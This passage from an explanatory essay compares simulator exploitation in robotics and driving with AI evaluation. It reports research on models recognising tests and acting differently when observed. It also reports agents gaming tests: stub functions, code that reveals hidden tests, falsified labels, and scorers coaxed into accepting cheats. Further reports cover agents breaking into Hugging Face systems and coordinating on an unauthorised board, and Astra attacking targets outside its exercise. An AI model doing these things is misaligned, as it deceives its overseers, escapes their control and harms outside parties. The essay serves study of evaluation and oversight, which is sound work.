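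Ratings also depended on which model wrote the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of their variation. All the judges tended to rate transcripts by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Asking about testing may also lead a model to consider the possibility when it otherwise wouldn't, and nobody checked whether the models answered honestly. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models would recognise unprompted.

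Other researchers count how often a model mentions testing without being asked. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so a monitor can search that reasoning for such remarks. The Astra system card reports such rates, some of them from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
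| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

Apollo tested Astra for three days in six environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised the tests.

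A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each. For every model, a monitoring model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers. Yet an internal signal separated test questions from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, though it barely predicted which answers would mention a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). The models may recognise tests without saying so, or the signal may partly reflect the style of the questions, since the ordinary ones came from casual chats.

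*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model stated awareness of being tested about as often in most safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The developers treat a high rate as a warning that a test looks contrived, but they don't treat a low rate as proof that the model was unaware.

Anthropic examines internal activations as well as text. In 43% of audit transcripts for its Mythos 5.2 model, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the published figures don't show whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, which readers would need to know to correct the test results.

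### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they appeared to be observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds only a weak connection between detecting tests and acting differently in open models, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one.

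Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't can mislead, because a suspicious request may prompt both the remark and a refusal. Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested are more informative. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this in September 2025 with tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning could increase them. Some of the models' good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the tests. But the experiment changed only awareness that the models had put into words, and tests built to provoke covert actions can't show how common such actions are in ordinary use.

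Researchers at Anthropic have instead suppressed the internal signals. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that suppressing some signals associated with fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The effects were smaller for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with a real request.

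*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which added one line to a coding task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. The line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. It reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that results from older models may not hold for their successors.

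Some older models respond to such cues as well. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models, most of them not recent, faced everyday dilemmas where a rule conflicted with a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested monitoring than when it ruled monitoring out, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Both experiments announced the observation, so they measure how models respond to being told, which may differ from how they respond when they work out for themselves that they are being tested.

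Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning contained references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

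The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised the test. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of runs. They succeeded in only 22.8% of runs when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. The researchers caution that the real sessions matched the test only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

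*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. A single rate of evaluation awareness combines these cases, although they push behaviour in opposite directions.

A robotics team can check whether a policy works outside simulation by running it on the real robot, where a fall or a dropped block does little harm. An equivalent trial of a language model's most serious behaviour may be unacceptable, so testers stay with simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which all the tools and networks were simulated. In one version, whose instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered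 in its reasoning that everything might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its behaviour.

If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But that judgement has to be right every time. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

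## From well-modelled machines to open-ended environments

The UK's AI Security Institute could not let Astra attack real companies to find out whether its simulated result would hold. Hwangbo and colleagues could check theirs by switching ANYmal on. Most of the robot projects worked under four conditions that made exploitation easier to contain:

- Engineers knew the simulator's main sources of error, or could find them with a few minutes of measurement.
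- They could measure success directly, for example by counting rotations or timing laps.
- Trials on the real machine were cheap, and it usually survived a failure.
- A trick that relied on a simulator error failed visibly in reality.

A team that loses one of these conditions has fewer ways to contain simulator exploitation. Without direct measurement, for example, repeated testing and repair may remove only the most visible failures. Driving is a middle case because a car obeys well-understood physics but shares the road with people, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

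### Driving among copies of the same policy

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, avoided modelling other drivers by hand by using *self-play*, in which one policy controls every road user in the simulator and learns from all of them. Each world in their simulator, Gigaflow, held up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The reward favoured reaching a destination and penalised collisions, red-light violations and harsh acceleration. Gigaflow drew the weight of each term at random for every road user, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No road user could see another's weights or destination. Randomizing the weights applied domain randomization to people's behaviour. Gigaflow also added noise to what the policy observed and to how its vehicles moved.

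Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team then ran the policy, without further training, in three simulators built by other groups. CARLA places hand-designed hazards along routes that take several minutes, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds from recorded traffic. The policy beat the best specialised policy in each. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and held their policy responsible for five. In many of the others, two road users already overlapped when the scene began, or the simulator's traffic swerved into the policy's car.

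These are better tests than another run in Gigaflow, because a policy that depended on some peculiarity of Gigaflow would have lost that advantage. The three simulators also score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas running one doesn't affect nuPlan's score, so the policy can't have succeeded everywhere by fitting one scoring rule. The tests aren't fully independent, however, because Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's, and simple rules control the traffic in all three simulators. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles as data, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. In nuPlan and Waymax, though, those data contained some errors from real recordings.

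In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence about real roads, because the test took place in Gigaflow, with less noise than in training and every driver set to put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work was entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world must wait for a transfer.

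### Two exploits on a map of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run it on a real car. Their early policies took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The team added a limit, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. They drew each car's friction coefficient at random from 0.7 to 1.3 and hid the value from the policy.

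They also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, so they made no meaningful progress. Adding missing physics and randomizing the rest helped with a car's own motion, at least when moving from one simulator to another.

The policy also found an exploit unrelated to physics. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises cars that cross it. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this exploit. In the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which their simulator allowed and CARLA did not.

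On a real street, a car that relied on impossible grip would slide off the road, and the engineers would see the problem at once. A car that drove round the stop line would reach its destination early, because nothing about a real road prevents the manoeuvre. This would count as a failure only if somebody watched for it or wrote a better rule. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane the car uses. As far as they know, Gigaflow treated red lights much as they had, yet its policy hardly ever ran them in CARLA, so training evidently doesn't always find this exploit.

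### Other drivers as a source of error

Self-play can also produce habits that work only among copies of the same policy. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a give-way line would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the line from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene, so the cars were apparently coordinating in some other way.

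*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) measured this sort of dependence. Policies trained by self-play caused almost no collisions in traffic that drove as they did. They did worse among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead, and training for 100 billion steps did not solve the problem. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random reward weights make policies much more robust, but someone has to search for good ranges for those weights. OpenAI's team had the same task when it manually set the randomization for its robot hand.

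It is hard to say how much of this is exploitation. A pushy policy may score well because simulated drivers always brake for it, which is an error in the simulator. It may also have had no practice with drivers who behave differently. Either way, engineers know roughly where the error lies but can't easily fix it. Hwangbo and colleagues recorded a few minutes of data and fitted a model of ANYmal's motors, but engineers can't do the same for every driver. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on roads, and it rewards the policy for driving as a large model of human drivers would.

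Scale is another possible remedy, though the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. On one set of CARLA routes, the two Tartu policies scored 29 and 30, while Gigaflow's scored 93. Gigaflow's policy had about ten times as many parameters and at least 15 times as much simulated experience, but it had also trained on versions of CARLA's maps.

### From simulated traffic to real roads

A policy that takes a list of vehicles as input still needs a way to detect them. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained policies on camera views of a simplified world in which cars and pedestrians are plain boxes. They then retrained only the part that interprets images, using matched pairs of simulated and real images. On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs photorealistic scenes, the best of these policies averaged 38.5 points, slightly more than policies of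 the same design that had learned from human driving. It scored 67.4 on easy scenes and 19.1 on hard ones. This is progress on the visual part of the reality gap, although the policies were still tested in simulation.

Experience on real roads is scarcer. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes putting a policy trained in CARLA on a full-sized vehicle without further training, and says such deployments remain very limited. It explains that many policies depend on inputs only a simulator can supply, such as a perfect view from above, and on how a simulated car responds to commands.

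In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at the company comma.ai trained driving policies in simulators built from recorded drives, then used the policies in a real driver-assistance system. One simulator redraws recorded images as if the car had been somewhere else, usually less than 4 metres away. The redrawn images contain visual flaws that get worse the farther the car is from its recorded position. The policy learned to use those flaws to predict what it should do next, which Goff and colleagues call cheating. Real camera images don't contain these flaws, so a policy that relied on them would do worse on the road.

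They also trained a world model that generates the video itself, using up to 400,000 one-minute recordings. It had errors too, and when they commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the video showed a smaller one. To prepare the policy for real cars, they varied factors such as wind and steering delays.

The policy did transfer from simulation to public roads, but the setting made this easier than it would be for a driverless car. The policy learned to imitate human drivers, so training did not push it to find whatever behaviour scored highest. A driver-assistance system also has a person behind the wheel who can correct its mistakes.

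Without that person, road trials are slow and put the public at risk. A team would need about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than US drivers do. Gigaflow can simulate that distance for less than 13 dollars. A single real car, driving day and night at the average speed in Gigaflow's long test, would need more than 14 years. A fleet would be faster, but every failure would happen among people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

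### Agents trained on software tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Developers can train these agents by reinforcement learning in artificial software environments. A typical environment contains a copy of a code project, a written request and automated tests. The agent earns reward if the tests pass.

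Such an environment can be more faithful than any robot simulator in one respect, because a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, works the same way in training as in a company. The likely errors are in the requests, which may not resemble what real users ask for, and in the tests, which check only part of what a user wants. Such differences can matter. Hsu and Arnesen found that models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real coding sessions.

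There is good evidence that agents do useful work outside these environments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who works at Anthropic, describes using many copies of a Claude model to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, but the agents took 11 days. At least two separate copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner merged the new version once Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks, had passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports.

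Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any official release, which supports the claim that the new code was in use.

Sumner's project met the conditions for containment unusually well. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and the agents worked on a separate copy of the code that he could have thrown away. The existing tests could check the new version because they were written in a different language from the program. But passing them did not prove that the new version was correct. Sumner wanted to replace Zig partly because Bun kept having memory errors that the same tests and round-the-clock automatic searches for crashes had failed to prevent.

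*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and each developer was submitting roughly twice as many as before. The company merged about the same share of them as before. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if AI-written code had often failed soon after merging.

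At the same time, the share of the company's changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote comments fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues therefore conclude that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the code may be as good as before or the company may have become less strict. They put more weight on what happened after merging, but warn that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

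Other organisations show a less clear decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop or use AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with them. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it. In the group with the strongest signs of automation, which the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. But the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and it fell only to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects.

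### Exploits that still work after deployment

Sumner's agents also showed that an instruction can go wrong even in a real environment. He asked them to make every part of the program compile. Some replaced functions that caused errors with *stubs*, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's work. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. The compiler had no bug to exploit. A stub compiles on every computer, so moving the code from a test environment to a customer's machine would not expose it the way a real floor exposes a gait that needs impossible grip.

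ANYmal's score on the real robot measured what the researchers wanted. With software, the score that people observe in use can itself be too high. Let $V$ be the share of tasks that an agent truly completes. In training, it gets credit for a further share $G_{\text{train}}$ by gaming the tests. In use, it wins acceptance for a further share $G_{\text{use}}$ by getting bad work past its users' tests and reviewers. The drop in its observed score after deployment is then

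$$(V + G_{\text{train}}) - (V + G_{\text{use}}) = G_{\text{train}} - G_{\text{use}}$$

If the gaming stops working in use, $G_{\text{use}}$ is zero and the drop measures all of the gaming. If the gaming works equally well in both settings, there is no drop, no matter how much gaming there is. The table uses invented numbers for an agent that actually completes 60% of its tasks.

| Kind of exploit | Score in training | Observed score in use | Tasks truly completed |
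|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on something absent in reality | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Also fools real tests and reviewers | 80% | 80% | 60% |

In the bottom row, a quarter of the accepted work is bad, although the transfer looks perfect. Good performance after transfer was strong evidence about ANYmal because a fall on a real floor could not pass as a successful step. It is weaker evidence about a software agent if the people accepting its work rely on the same kinds of checks the agent learned to satisfy.

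Bad work can still be discovered later. Suppose a quarter of the accepted changes are bad and the company finds and undoes half of them within a few months. The share of changes it has to undo then rises by 12.5 percentage points, which He and colleagues could hardly have missed. If the company finds only 2% of the bad changes in that time, the share rises by half a percentage point, which ordinary variation could hide. Their results therefore count strongly against widespread gaming that people soon notice, but only weakly against gaming that leaves working software with hidden defects.

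They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the 7 or 14 days after merging such a change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This is also mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix involved the same files, and some defects take longer than two weeks to appear.

An audit could estimate $G_{\text{use}}$ more directly. If experts examined 100 accepted changes chosen at random and found no gaming, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of gaming was below about 3%. They would have to use checks that the agent had not learned to satisfy, and even those checks might miss some defects. The audit would also take a lot of expert time, which became scarce in the company that He and colleagues followed.

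### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, ran into the measurement problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

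METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

All three estimates use the same model and the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The lowest may be too low, because Sol might have solved some tasks honestly if it had not cheated on them. The highest gives Sol full credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Kadian and colleagues also found that their ranking of robots depended on the test settings, but they could compare those settings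 with the robots' actual driving. METR had no independent measure of how long a task Sol could complete.

These results concern behaviour during testing and don't establish how often Sol cheats for real users. METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. The results also don't prove that Sol learned to cheat in its training environments. A model trained to pass automatic tests could well have learned it there, but showing that would require data from the training.

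METR is somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was easy to see. OpenAI monitors how its models are used inside the company, and it had found incidents of misbehaviour and shared them with METR, which suggests that it would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But METR says it could become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A robotics team doesn't face this ambiguity, since a robot that falls less often is walking better. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

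### Trials that affect other people's systems

Software can be easier to test than a robot. Sumner stopped his agents, changed their instructions and restarted them several times. About two minutes into the first full run, some agents began using commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unsaved work. Later, the tests used so much disk space that the computer crashed several times. Sumner hadn't anticipated these problems, but he could repair them because they affected only his own project. The robot hand and the racing drones were also developed through repeated testing and repair.

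That protection depends on the agent's actions staying inside the trial. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately, but coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had found a way to cheat on the test and then tried to get its scoring system to accept the cheats.

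A walking policy that exploits its simulator cannot affect anything outside it until someone puts it on a robot. These agents acted on the outside world during the test, before anyone had decided to deploy them there. OpenAI's earlier team could choose a safe place for the first failure, where a robot hand dropped a block, but the engineers testing these agents could not. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such failures happen, but it shows that a test environment for software agents may fail to keep the harm from a mistake small.

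Finding the cause is also harder than it was for the robots. Miki and colleagues traced ANYmal's trouble on stairs to a sloping surface and rebuilt the stairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address the causes. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

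### Repairing the environment

Repairs can work on software agents too. After Sumner noticed the stubs and long comments, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He says the behaviour stopped within a few hours. This is one person's account of one project, without a count of stubs before and after, and the rule could also have led the agents to keep writing stubs with shorter comments. But the next step was Bun's test suite, where a function that did nothing would have failed any test that needed it.

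Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that self-play could help train agents that work alongside people in digital settings as well as physical ones. For software agents, Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend randomly varied environments. These should help when an exploit depends on a detail that varies between environments, but they will not remove exploits that are rewarded in every environment because of a shared error.

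Developers could make gaming less reliable by varying the scoring as well, for example with hidden tests or different reviewers. Suppose that a trick earns a reward of $r$ when it goes unnoticed and costs $c$ when a check catches it, which happens with probability $p$. Compared with getting no reward, the trick loses on average if

$$p\,c > (1-p)\,r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{r}{r+c}$$

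The robot hand earned 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for a drop. If a trick earned 5 points when it went unnoticed and lost 20 when caught, catching it more than a fifth of the time would be enough to make its average reward negative. The checks would not have to be perfect, just as the hand's randomized simulators did not have to be accurate.

The analogy fails in one important way, because real friction doesn't depend on the policy. A grip that works across a wide range of friction will therefore probably work on the real hand. In software, the chance of detection, $p$, depends on the trick. Training that discourages tricks with a high $p$ can still leave those with a low $p$ worthwhile, so an agent may move from crude gaming to gaming that its reviewers can't recognise. Sisask and colleagues could add a penalty for crossing a junction on red because they had seen cars do it.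 They have not yet found a general way to check by program whether a car has given way properly, and good work in an open-ended software project is usually harder to specify than that.
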